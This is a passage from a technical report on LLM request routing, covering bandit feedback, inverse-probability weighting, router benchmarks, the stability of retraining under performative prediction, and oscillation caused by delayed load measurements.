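The result depends heavily on α. With α = 1, A's score stays at 0.71 while B's falls towards 0.70, so A could go unchosen for thousands of requests. If both modules were five points better, A might go unchosen for ever, because B's score would level off at 0.75. Versions of the algorithm with a guarantee therefore let the bonus grow slowly with the total number of requests. Poon, Dai and colleagues (2026) proved such a guarantee in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution*, for conversations in which each answer changes the next prompt.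 The total loss compared with the best choice at each step grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss shrinks towards zero.

With more features, the bonus depends on the type of request. Suppose x records only whether a request is about code or prose, and a module has handled 100 code requests and no prose. With α = 1, its bonus is about 0.10 on code and 1 on prose. The router can therefore stop testing the module on code and still try it on prose.

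### When every module's loss is known

If the system can measure all the modules on every request, it doesn't need exploration. A standard method for this case is exponential weighting. Let Lᵢ be module i's total loss so far, counting 1 for each failure. The router picks module i with probability

pᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ),

which is a softmax over the negative losses. The learning rate η plays the part of the gain.

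With η = 0.5, each failure multiplies a module's weight by about 0.61. If A fails on the first request and B succeeds, A's probability drops to 38%. The system keeps measuring A whether or not the router picks it, so the early failure soon stops mattering. After 100 requests, A will typically have 20 failures and B 30. A's weight is then e⁵ (about 148) times B's, and A gets more than 99% of the traffic.

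The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of requests. With N modules, T requests, losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, the expected total loss exceeds that of the best single module by at most √(T ln N ÷ 2). For ten modules and 10,000 requests, the limit is about 107 extra failures, or 1.1 percentage points in the failure rate.

The drawback of running every module is the extra computation. OrcaRouter's developers ran ten models on each of 5,000 prompts before deployment, which took 50,000 model calls. Doing the same for every live request would remove the reason for having a router.

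### Dividing by the probability of the choice

Exponential weighting goes wrong if the router records losses only for the chosen module. Suppose the router sends each request to A with probability 80% and to B with probability 20%. In 100 requests, A handles about 80 and fails on 16, while B handles about 20 and fails on 6. A has the larger total loss only because it handled more requests.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each observed loss by the probability that the module was chosen. A's total becomes 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 and B's becomes 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30, which are the totals expected if each had handled all 100 requests. In general, if a module has loss ℓ on a request and is chosen with probability p, it contributes ℓ ÷ p when chosen and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is p × (ℓ ÷ p) = ℓ.

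This estimate is noisy for modules that the system rarely chooses. If the system chooses a module with probability 1%, each observed failure counts as 100. If that module fails 30% of the time, its estimated failure rate over 10,000 requests has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 if the system had measured it every time. Exp3, the bandit version of exponential weighting, uses these weighted losses. For ten modules and 10,000 requests, its upper bound on extra failures is about 679, compared with 107 when the system measures every module on every request.

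When the probability is zero, the correction fails completely. If a router never sends medical requests to B, the log contains no medical results for B, and the sum is zero. B then looks perfect if the log records losses, or useless if it records successes. Reweighting can't fix this because the log has no evidence of how B handles medical requests.

Zero probabilities are common in practice. OrcaRouter's frozen mode always uses the model with the highest prediction. LinUCB explores, but it always picks the model with the highest score, so for any given request and history that model has probability 1 and the rest have 0. Neither router's log can support the correction. A router that chooses at random between two modules on 10% of requests gives each a probability of at least 5%, which is enough for the correction.

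*Agentic Routing* therefore recommends logging the probability of each choice and using either this weighting or a "doubly robust" estimate. The doubly robust estimate starts with a predicted reward for every model. For the chosen model, it then adds the prediction error (actual reward minus predicted reward) divided by the probability of choosing that model. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. A model with zero probability of being chosen never gets a correction, so its estimate is only as good as the prediction. *Agentic Routing* also recommends exploring when the router is uncertain. This would probably miss the most persistent errors, because a router that is confidently wrong about a module would not be uncertain enough to trigger a new test.

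### BaRP

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) describes a router, BaRP, that learns only from the results of the models it chooses and lets the user set the trade-off between quality and cost. A small neural network takes the prompt and two weights, such as 0.7 for quality and 0.3 for cost, and produces a probability for each model. During training, the system picks a model at random according to these probabilities. The reward is the quality weight times the model's score, minus the cost weight times its price on a capped scale.

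The update uses REINFORCE, which makes the chosen model more likely if its reward was above the batch average and less likely if it was below. REINFORCE follows the gradient of the log probability, which equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so the update already includes inverse-probability weighting. Another term rewards spreading probability across the models, which encourages continued exploration. After training, BaRP picks the most probable model.

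The tests used recorded answers from RouterBench and two question-answering datasets. RouterDC and GraphRouter, two competing routers, were trained on every model's result for each prompt.

| Router | Score on five familiar tasks | Score on three new tasks | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 34.5% | 29.1% | $0.05 |
| Always the largest model | 70.9% | 64.5% | $3.29 |
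| RouterDC | 63.7% | 44.6% | $0.79 |
| GraphRouter | 65.4% | 52.5% | $0.94 |
| BaRP | 73.6% | 66.1% | $0.47 |

The router with the least information did best, which is odd because extra information shouldn't make a router worse. Its lead over RouterDC and GraphRouter probably reflects differences in design or tuning. The training was also easier than deployment would be. Wei and colleagues went through the same prompts 100 times, sampling a model each time, so BaRP could learn how several models did on the same prompt. A live router normally gets one answer per request. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that training on fixed logs differs from learning continuously from live feedback.

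The BaRP paper also compares learning methods, with quality and cost weighted equally. REINFORCE, which BaRP uses, scored 74.3%, random exploration with a linear model 65.6%, and LinUCB 61.7%. The paper attributes the gap to the linear methods being too simple for the task. But in a separate test, replacing the last part of BaRP's network with a linear layer lowered its score only to 74.0%, so something else must explain most of the gap.

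BaRP did much worse in the *RouterWorld* tests by Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026). They gave each router about 40,000 training requests, with the results of either all seven candidate models or one picked at random. They then measured how often the router chose the fastest model that answered correctly. BaRP did so 21.5% of the time when trained with all the results but 9.7% when trained with one, barely above the 9.1% from always using the largest model. The best router's rate fell from 39.6% to 19.5%.

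Because the choices in the log were random, the routers' own past choices cannot explain the drop. One result per request doesn't show whether a faster model would also have been right, so the routers shifted to large models that are usually right. On average, they chose a model with a correct answer 24.7 percentage points more often, but the models they chose were slower.

### PILOT and OrcaRouter

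A router needs less exploration if it starts with better estimates. PILOT, the router of Panda and colleagues, first learns from public data in which people compared two models' answers to the same prompt. From this data it gives each model a list of numbers, which should be close to the lists that represent the prompts the model suits. LinUCB then starts from the models' lists instead of from zero. Panda and colleagues show that this improves the theoretical guarantee if the starting values are at least as close to the true values as zero is. PILOT uses a separate rule to ration spending over a block of requests.

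On RouterBench, PILOT reached 93% of GPT-4's performance at 25% of its cost. On the general-knowledge test MMLU alone, it reached 86% at 27% of the cost. It sent 94% of the school mathematics problems to Claude v1, which did well on them and was cheaper than GPT-4. This evaluation also used recorded answers. Panda and colleagues let PILOT explore on one part of the data and took the performance figures from another, where it always used the model with the best estimate.

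OrcaRouter's developers first ran all ten models on a set of prompts, which is more expensive than running only the chosen model. They fitted the estimates to the complete results before any learning from the chosen model alone. They compared several training methods on RouterArena, a benchmark of 8,400 requests whose score combines accuracy and cost.

| Training | RouterArena score |
|---|---|
| None: always use DeepSeek-chat | 70.31 |
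| LinUCB from zero, chosen model's reward only | 69.81 |
| The same, with some random choices | 70.71 |
| The same, after trying each model a minimum number of times | 70.74 |
| Submitted version: all models' rewards first, then chosen only | 72.08 |
| All models' rewards on the test requests themselves | 73.54 to 74.05 |
| Best model for each request, chosen in hindsight | 80.72 |

Learning from scratch with bandit feedback was no better than always using one cheap model, and explicit exploration added less than a point. The router may have had too little data. If each of the 5,000 training prompts yields one reward, the router has to estimate 424 coefficients for each model from an average of 500 rewards. When it sees every model's reward for every prompt, it has 5,000 per model. A variant that explored by adding random noise to its estimates ended up using only about two of the ten models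 and scored 70.00.

The submitted version answered 75.5% of requests correctly at $1.00 per 1,000, while DeepSeek-chat answered 70.3% correctly at $0.10 per 1,000. Bao and colleagues don't report a score for the full-information start alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the later bandit updates helped.

None of these results come from live user traffic. For BaRP and PILOT, the researchers replayed stored answers and hid those of the models the router had not chosen. OrcaRouter's developers trained its bandit the same way and froze it for the final test. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) comes closer to deployment because it compares several bandit routers while calling the models live, but its questions still come from fixed benchmarks in mathematics and science. Replay lets researchers check what the other models would have done, but it doesn't capture missing or late rewards,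 or how users respond to the answers they get.

### When the best module changes

A router can avoid all these problems by not learning after deployment, but it then can't respond when a model gets worse. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested a LinUCB router designed for such changes. The router gives old observations less weight, so that one from 333 requests ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. It also raises the exploration bonus of any model it hasn't used for a while, so it may try that model again even if its last results were bad.

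In a replay of stored answers, Taberner-Miller lowered the reward for Mistral-Large from about 0.92 to 0.75 for 608 requests and then restored it. The model's share of traffic fell from 71% to 50%, then rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests. The router responded much more strongly to the decline than to the recovery, as one would expect when most of the evidence comes from the models in use. When Taberner-Miller added a new model, the router sent it 20 requests unconditionally. The router then adopted the model when it was good and cheap, and rejected it in every run when it was bad.

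*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) provides a stronger case for continued learning, from video streaming. A video player has to choose a quality level for every few seconds of video without knowing how fast the network will be. He and Liu kept five existing methods for making this choice as fixed experts. A short list of rules selects one expert based on recent network speed and the amount of video already downloaded. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the first rules from measurements on five 3G datasets. He and Liu then introduced four other networks, including 5G and Wi-Fi, one at a time.

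The new networks changed the ranking of the experts. On the 3G datasets, the three experts trained by machine learning were best. On the 5G network, their average scores were between 1.05 and 1.58, while two hand-designed controllers averaged 3.81 and 4.03. The score is the video's bitrate minus penalties for stalls and changes in quality.

| Policy | Five 3G datasets | Four later networks | All nine |
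|---|---|---|---|
| First rules, never revised | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.43 |
| Best single expert for everything | 1.37 | 2.03 | 1.66 |
| Neural router, retrained without a check | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| Revised rules | 1.58 | 2.06 | 1.79 |
| Best expert for each dataset | 1.59 | 2.20 | 1.86 |

The fixed rules did worse overall than using one expert throughout. For each new network, the language model received measurements from 16 recorded viewing sessions and rewrote the rules. In simulation, He and Liu tested each new version and deployed it only if it raised the average score by at least 0.01 and left no network more than 0.01 below its previous best. Of 40 proposals, 12 passed. The check matters because retraining can make a router worse, as it did when it lowered the neural router's 3G score from 1.55 to 1.44. The revised rules also beat the best single expert, 2.52 to 2.31, in a real video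 player on recorded network conditions.

However, ReForge compares all five experts on each session instead of learning from bandit feedback. The speed of a recorded network is the same whichever expert is used, so the simulator can replay the session with each one. A bad early result therefore can't stop a good expert from being tried again. Language models have no such simulator, and the nearest equivalent is to run every model on a sample of requests.

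Li and colleagues warn that supervised routers trained on their own past decisions reinforce their initial blind spots. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a router's calibration drifts as models and traffic change, and they recommend continued monitoring on a held-out or human-graded sample. ReForge supports both points, since revising its rules improved them only when the revision used evidence about experts that the current rules would not have chosen.

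A language-model router can collect similar evidence by sending a small share of requests to models picked at random. With ten models and 100,000 requests a day, a 1% share gives each model about 100 requests a day. If the success rate of the random choices averages ten percentage points below that of the usual ones, the overall rate falls by a tenth of a point. At a success rate near 80%, one day's sample for a model has a standard error of four points, which is small enough to detect a fall as large as the one Taberner-Miller simulated. Telling apart two models whose success rates differ by two points would take about a month.

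## Retraining a router on data it helped to produce

Many routers change only when engineers train a replacement on the current router's logs. Whether repeated retraining converges depends largely on how strongly each router affects the data used to train the next one.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of predictions that change what they predict, which they call performative. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory writes θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Retraining repeats two steps:

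1. Deploy the model with parameters θ and collect data from D(θ).
2. Find the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploy them next.

For a router, θ is the set of weights it uses to choose a model for each request, and the data are the logged requests and their results.

### A stable router need not be the best one

Parameters are performatively stable if retraining on the data they produce returns the same parameters. They are performatively optimal if no other parameters would have a lower loss when each set is measured on the data it produces. A stable router is therefore the best one for its own data, but another router might have a lower loss on the data it would produce.

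The following example adapts a coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues to a router that predicts whether users will accept a small model's answer. Suppose the interface shows users the prediction, which sways them. For an easy request, the router predicts an acceptance rate of 0.5 + θ, and the true rate is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For a hard request, the prediction is 0.5 − θ, and the true rate is 0.3 − 0.2θ. The stable value is θ = 0.25, where the router predicts 75% acceptance for easy requests and users accept 75% of those answers. The average squared error at that value is 0.1875.

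At θ = 0.333 the router predicts 83% acceptance and users accept only 77% of the time, yet the squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The exaggerated prediction makes users more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Retraining still moves θ away from this optimum, to 0.267, then 0.253, and on towards 0.25, because on the data already collected the exaggeration only adds error.

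### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/m < 1.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the examples must be shifted to turn one set of data into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or parameters change. The strong convexity m is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss is pictured as a bowl, a large m means steep sides, so a given push moves the lowest point only a little.

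Suppose the deployed parameters are a distance e from the stable point. The data then differ from the stable router's data by at most εe. The slope of the loss at the stable point is zero on the stable router's own data, so it is at most βεe on the new data. Because the loss has curvature of at least m, its minimum on the new data is at most βεe/m from the stable point. Each retraining therefore multiplies the router's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/m.

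| Largest possible error after | 0 rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.49 | 6.19 |

The bound guarantees that the error shrinks at a ratio of 0.5, but allows it to shrink or grow at 1.2. Perdomo and colleagues show that the limit of 1 cannot be raised in general, because for any ratio of 1 or more there are cases in which retraining never converges. For example, suppose a router estimates a single number by averaging, and the true value is 1 plus 1.2 times the deployed estimate. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, growing without limit. With 0.5 in place of 1.2, they are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

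The condition also requires the data to change gradually as the parameters change, and a router with a threshold can violate that. Suppose a router sends every request to a small model if it estimates that model's success rate to be at least 0.5, and otherwise sends it only the easy ones. If the small model fails on the full mix but succeeds on the easy requests, the estimate alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Real routers also make all-or-nothing choices. The combined effect of these choices may still be fairly smooth over many varied requests, but where models are tied, as on most RouterBench requests, a small change in the weights could redirect a lot of traffic.

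### Strong feedback and neural routers

The condition is sufficient, not necessary. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when feedback is strong. Hardt assumes that each outcome combines a stable signal, such as a model's real quality, with an echo of the last prediction. A penalty of strength δ discourages large predictions during training. Each round then gives

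new prediction = (signal + b × old prediction) ÷ (1 + δ),

where b is the strength of the echo. This converges if the size of b is less than 1 + δ. With b = 1.2 and no penalty, the predictions run away. With δ = 0.5, each round multiplies the error by 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8, and the predictions settle at about 3.3 times the signal. They are too large, but they rank the options correctly. That is enough for a router that only compares quality. It is not enough for one that subtracts cost from quality, because the inflated quality would swamp the cost.

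Even the ranking can be wrong if the echo is stronger for some models than for others. Suppose model A has a signal of 0.8 and an echo of 0.2, while model B has a signal of 0.5 and an echo of 0.9. With δ = 0.5, Hardt's formula gives 0.8 ÷ 1.3 = 0.62 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 for B, so B ranks first even though it is the worse model.

Hardt also shows how to estimate the echo from two successive updates. If a prediction moves by 0.40 and then by 0.32, the multiplier is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8, and b is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. An operator could make this estimate early, provided the samples are large and nothing else changes in the meantime.

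Large neural routers do not satisfy the assumption of strong convexity, which implies that only one set of parameters has the lowest loss. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every prediction the same, so a network normally has many equally good sets of parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by measuring the distance between predictions instead of parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever network produced it.

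In return, they need a stricter assumption about the data: any example that can occur under one deployed model must be possible under every other. A router that never sends medical requests to a cheap model violates this assumption, so exploration helps with convergence as well as learning. Their experiments used neural networks on real data with simulated shifts and did not test routing.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop the assumptions about how data respond to the model. They note that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable above a ratio of 1, and that with thresholds one may not exist. They instead pick at random from the successive models produced by a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average extra loss compared with the best fixed model shrinks to zero, such as exponential weighting. No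 single model would have done noticeably better than this mixture on the data the mixture generates.

In the alternating example, the operator could retrain on all the records so far instead of only the latest batch. The estimate would then stay near 0.5, and a mixture of the successive routers would be close to stable. The small model would still get the full mix of requests about half the time and fail on it.

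### A router for two ways of answering

In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to a router whose two modules were a fast and a slow mode of one frozen language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The fast mode answers directly. The slow mode reasons before answering school mathematics problems, and on general-knowledge questions it takes the most common of five direct answers. They generated ten answers per mode for each of 19,254 questions in advance and used these stored answers throughout.

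The router is a logistic regression, which converts five numbers describing the question into a probability h that the slow mode will win. It uses the slow mode with probability 0.1 + 0.8h, so each mode always has at least a 10% chance. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 questions. For each one, let the router choose a mode five times, and take a stored answer for each choice.
2. Score each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not, minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens generated.
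3. Label the question with the mode of the best of the five answers. The label counts for more when the best slow and best fast answers are further apart, and for nothing when only one mode appears.
4. Fit the router to the labels, with a penalty on large parameters, and deploy it.

The labels depend on the router because a mode that appears more often has more chances to produce the best-scoring answer. If the modes were equally good and scores never tied, a question with four slow answers and one fast answer would get the label "slow" 80% of the time.

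The router started out using the slow mode half the time. At the stable point it used it 53.0% of the time, and its average score (utility) had risen from 0.483 to 0.500. Nearly all the change came from mathematics, where slow-mode use reached 56.5% and utility rose from 0.413 to 0.452. On general knowledge, slow-mode use was 50.2% and utility stayed at 0.539.

This router was stable, but its utility was far below the best available. Gao and colleagues' figures for the two modes imply that using the slow mode every time would give a utility of about 0.634, and using it 90% of the time, the router's maximum, would give about 0.604. The shortfall is probably mainly due to the penalty, which pulls the router towards an even split between the modes. The same penalty provides the strong convexity that the convergence proof requires, so weakening it to gain utility would also weaken the guarantee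 of convergence.

The measured feedback strength was 0.066. Near the stable point, a small error in one router's parameters therefore shrank to at most about 6.6% of its size in the next router. Gao and colleagues calculated a worst-case limit of 0.852 for this router, nearly 13 times as high. They report the router's results at round 55, the first round at which the worst-case limit guarantees a remaining error below 0.001. If the measured strength held throughout, four rounds would be enough.

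Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to know how precisely limited data can locate the stable point. A 95% confidence region is a range of parameter values calculated to contain its target in 95% of repeated experiments. Over 10,000 repetitions, the 95% regions they calculated after one round of training contained the stable point only 84.9% of the time.

The regions were calculated correctly, but for the wrong router. One round of data from the even split can locate only the router that unlimited data from that split would produce, and the regions contained that router 95.3% of the time. Deploying that router changes the labels, so the stable point is slightly different. A larger first sample would make this worse, because it would shrink the region around the wrong point. After 55 rounds, with a margin for the remaining error, the regions contained the stable point 98.6% of the time.

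Chance errors also carry over, because an error in one router changes the data used to train the next. If a fraction g of each error carries over, the variance of the error settles at 1 ÷ (1 − g²) times that of a single round. At g = 0.066, this adds only 0.4% to the variance, and ignoring it made no visible difference in the routing experiment.

To study stronger feedback, Gao and colleagues simulated a lender whose predictions affect which borrowers apply. The measured feedback strength was 0.57, enough to raise the variance by almost half. Confidence intervals calculated after one round contained the stable point only 4.4% of the time. After 20 rounds, intervals that ignored inherited errors contained it 92.1% of the time, compared with 96.6% for intervals that accounted for them. An operator therefore needs to measure the strength of the feedback before trusting an ordinary confidence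 interval. The routing result alone does not show that feedback is usually weak, because the questions and stored answers were fixed and the router could affect only the labels.

### Retraining the modules as well

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that retrains its cheaper models along with its router. The system has four tiers, from DistilBERT, a small text model, to GPT-4-Turbo, which costs about 800 times as much. The router predicts the cheapest tier that will do a task well enough. If the uncertainty of the chosen model's answer is too high, a cascade passes the request up a tier. Uncertainty is one minus the average probability of the answer's tokens.

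The cascade sets its thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses labelled examples to limit an error rate. For each task and tier, Guo and colleagues take 500 examples, keep those the model answered acceptably, and set the threshold so that about 95% of their uncertainty scores fall below it. This limits how many good answers the cascade escalates needlessly. Guo and colleagues state that it limits missed failures (bad answers that the cascade keeps) to 5% of requests, but it does not. If a model were right 60% of the time and its uncertainty scores were distributed the same way for right and wrong answers, the cascade would keep 95% of both, and 38% of all requests would be missed failures. The measured rate was 4.2%, so the uncertainty scores must have been informative, but the calibration doesn't guarantee that. When 20% of the requests came from a different domain, the rate rose to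 8.1%.

The retraining loop then works as follows:

1. Collect the requests that the cascade escalated.
2. Group similar ones, and rank the groups by size times the average gap in quality.
3. Have GPT-4-Turbo write answers for the hardest requests in the top groups, and add a random sample of ordinary requests.
4. Fine-tune the cheaper models on these answers.
5. Retrain the router, recalibrate the thresholds and repeat until the cost stops falling.

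The table gives results on a benchmark of six tasks from finance, customer service and law. Cost and quality are percentages of the figures for GPT-4-Turbo alone.

| Iteration | Requests handled by the two cheapest tiers | Requests handled by GPT-4-Turbo | Cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 11% | 20.3% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 74% | 8% | 17.8% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 79% | 6% | 16.3% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 81% | 5% | 15.9% | 97.1% |

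Fine-tuning on the same amount of randomly chosen data reduced the cost only to 18.4%, so the escalated requests were useful training data. This is a beneficial form of training reinforcement, since the cheap models improve and then receive more traffic. The router is also fairly safe from estimate reinforcement, because its training labels come from running every model on every training request. But the loop learns only from escalated requests, so when a cheap model is confidently wrong, the cascade keeps the answer and the error never enters the fine-tuning data.

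Three experts compared 400 of the system's responses with GPT-4-Turbo's, half of them customer-service replies and half financial summaries. They rated 74.5% of the system's responses as equal or better, but most of those were ties. The system's response was better in 8% of the customer-service cases and worse in 27%. For summaries, it was better in 11% and worse in 24%. About a third of the worse responses, or roughly 8% of the total, were substantially worse.

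In an eight-week customer-service pilot with about 5,000 requests a day, the system cost 58% less than GPT-4-Turbo alone would have. Auditors found 2.6% of 500 responses unacceptable, compared with 1.8% under the previous system. The pilot had no randomised comparison group. The retraining loop ran on benchmark data rather than the pilot's logs, so the pilot tested only the system that the loop had produced. Live traffic also contained sources of failure that the benchmark lacked, such as errors in scanned documents and references to earlier parts of a conversation.

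### Why analysing the router alone is not enough

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same router always produces the same data, which is no longer true once the modules learn too. If Guo and colleagues redeployed their first router after the third iteration, it would produce different records because the cheap models had improved.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to data that depend on their own past. One of its examples can describe a router and a cheap model. Let d be the model's skill and θ the router's estimate of it. Each retraining sets θ to the latest d. The model's next skill is 1 + εd + εθ, where εd reflects the old skill it keeps and εθ reflects the extra traffic it gets to learn from when the router's estimate is higher.

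With ε = 0.6, the next skill is 1 + 1.2d because θ equals d, so any deviation grows by 20% a round until something outside the equation stops it, such as a limit on the model's ability. An analyst who looked only at the router's influence would find a ratio of 0.6 and wrongly expect the loop to settle. The example converges only if ε is below 0.5, whereas without memory it would converge for any ε below 1. Waiting for the model's skill to settle before each router update does not help, because each update then multiplies the error by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

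Several components that learn from the same outcomes can also destabilise one another. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that learners predicting a shared outcome can become unstable and even chaotic if their updates are too large. RouteNLP updates a router, a set of thresholds and three models in every iteration. Farina and Perdomo's result on random mixtures also covers several learners and data with memory, but it guarantees only stability, not good routing.

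Modules can also change without the operator retraining anything. Moslem and Kelleher warn that a router becomes stale when providers add, remove or update models, although some newer routers can take on new models without retraining. During the RouteNLP pilot, the team replaced GPT-4-Turbo with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for classification requests. Nobody had retrained the router, but the share of requests handled by the two cheapest tiers fell from 81% to 74%.

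In four of five runs, RouteNLP's costs stopped falling after three iterations, and in the fifth they stopped after four. This is some evidence that the combined loop settles, at least on a fixed set of requests, but it doesn't show how much of the savings came from the router and how much from the models. Guo and colleagues could test this by running the first router with the final models and the final router with the first models. If the first router with the final models cost nearly as little as the full system, the savings would come mainly from better models, and an analysis of the router's parameters would have missed most of what changed.

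## Delay, stale measurements and oscillation

The theory of retraining assumes that each new router learns from data its immediate predecessor produced. Live routers often have to act on older measurements. A load report takes time to arrive, a quality score may have to wait for a vote, and a request on its way to a module may not yet appear in that module's queue. Any of these delays can make the router overshoot.

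### How much gain a delay allows

Let x(t) be the routing error at step t, such as the number of percentage points by which a module's share of traffic exceeds its target. At each step, the router removes a fraction k of the error it measured d steps ago:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

Here k is the gain. The router's setting is the running total of its corrections, so this is integral control, like DeepSeek's rule for expert load. The table shows how a sudden error of 10 points changes over time with a gain of 0.8 and three delays.

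| Delay | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

With current measurements, the error almost disappears in two steps. With a one-step delay, the router keeps cutting traffic after the excess is gone, but each swing is smaller than the last. With a two-step delay, the same gain makes the swings grow.

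The error dies out only if k lies between 0 and 2·sin(π/(4d+2)). The derivation has four steps:

1. Try a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ. Substituting it into the rule gives k = zᵈ(1 − z). This equation has d + 1 roots, some of them complex numbers, which represent oscillations. The error dies out if every root has a size below 1.
2. When k is very small and positive, one root is just below 1 and any others are near 0, so the loop is stable. As k rises, stability ends when a root first reaches size 1.
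3. A root of size 1 is a point on the unit circle at some angle θ. Its distance from the number 1 is 2·sin(θ/2). Multiplying by zᵈ changes only the direction, so k = 2·sin(θ/2).
4. Since k is a positive real number, the directions have to cancel. The direction of 1 − z is θ/2 − π/2, and zᵈ adds dθ. Setting the sum to zero gives θ = π/(2d+1), the smallest angle that works, and therefore k = 2·sin(π/(4d+2)).

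| Delay d | Upper limit on k | Largest k without overshoot | Length of one full swing at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 10 steps |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.067 | 22 steps |

At the upper limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink. The delayed router in the report's first numerical example, which cycled between 55% and 45%, was at this limit because it had a gain of 1 and a delay of one turn.

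The third column is dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹, the largest k for which the equation in step 1 has a positive real root. At any higher gain, the error always swings past zero, even in a stable loop. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) proves that, given a further technical condition, gains up to this value are safe even if the gain and the delay change from step to step, as long as the delay never exceeds d. An operator who knows only the longest likely delay could therefore use the third column as a cautious setting.

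The same equation describes neural network training in which processors compute corrections from weights that have since changed. *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) and *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2019) both derive the limit on k, which here is the learning rate times the curvature of the loss. For long delays the limit is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the gain a system can use. Giladi and colleagues trained an image classifier until it settled, then added a delay and tried different learning rates. The highest rate at which the network stayed at the solution it had reached was inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula predicts. This was a demanding test of a one-variable equation, because the network had millions of weights, but it did not involve routing.

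### Several routers reading one old report

Sending each request to the least busy module is a harsher rule than the one above because the size of the difference in load has no effect. A module with one request fewer than the next least busy module gets all the traffic, just as it would with a hundred fewer.

Suppose ten routers share five modules. Each router receives four requests a second and each module can complete up to ten, so 40 requests arrive each second and the modules have capacity for 50. All the routers read the same load report, which updates once a second. The table shows the number of requests at each module.

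| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 53 |
| After 1 second | 38 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 44 |
| After 2 seconds | 28 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58 |

All ten routers first pick A, then B. After two seconds, three modules are idle and the other two hold 58 requests. Splitting the requests evenly would have left 33 requests. Michael Mitzenmacher called this pattern "herd behavior" in the 1990s, according to *Practical Load Balancing for Content Requests in Peer-to-Peer Networks*.

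More accurate reports can make herding worse if they lead more routers to pick the same target. *Stochastic Coordination in Heterogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (2021) attributes this to routing rules that ignore the other routers, not to the information itself. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) simulated 10 routers and 100 servers and found that routers using inaccurate estimates did much better than routers that all joined the shortest queue. *Distributed Dispatching in the Parallel Server Model* (2020) lists Netflix, Fastly and the load balancers HAProxy and NGINX among those that report using limited queue information to avoid herding.

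A single router can also herd if it receives many requests between reports. *Network Load Balancing Methods* (2017) proposes that the router add each request it sends to the last reported queue length, and discard these additions when a new report arrives. This works less well with several routers, because each one counts only its own requests. In the example, the ten routers would send about 25 requests to A, 15 to B and none to the rest.

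A router can also work without live queue lengths. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (Guo, Jasin and Lin, 2026) assigns each language model a penalty that reflects the long-run average waiting that an extra request causes. In experiments with two types of job, this method's average cost was 5.8% lower than that of a policy that ignored queueing delay. Such a router can't crowd requests onto one model because of a stale queue report, but it also can't respond to a sudden burst.

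### Why the spread of the delay matters

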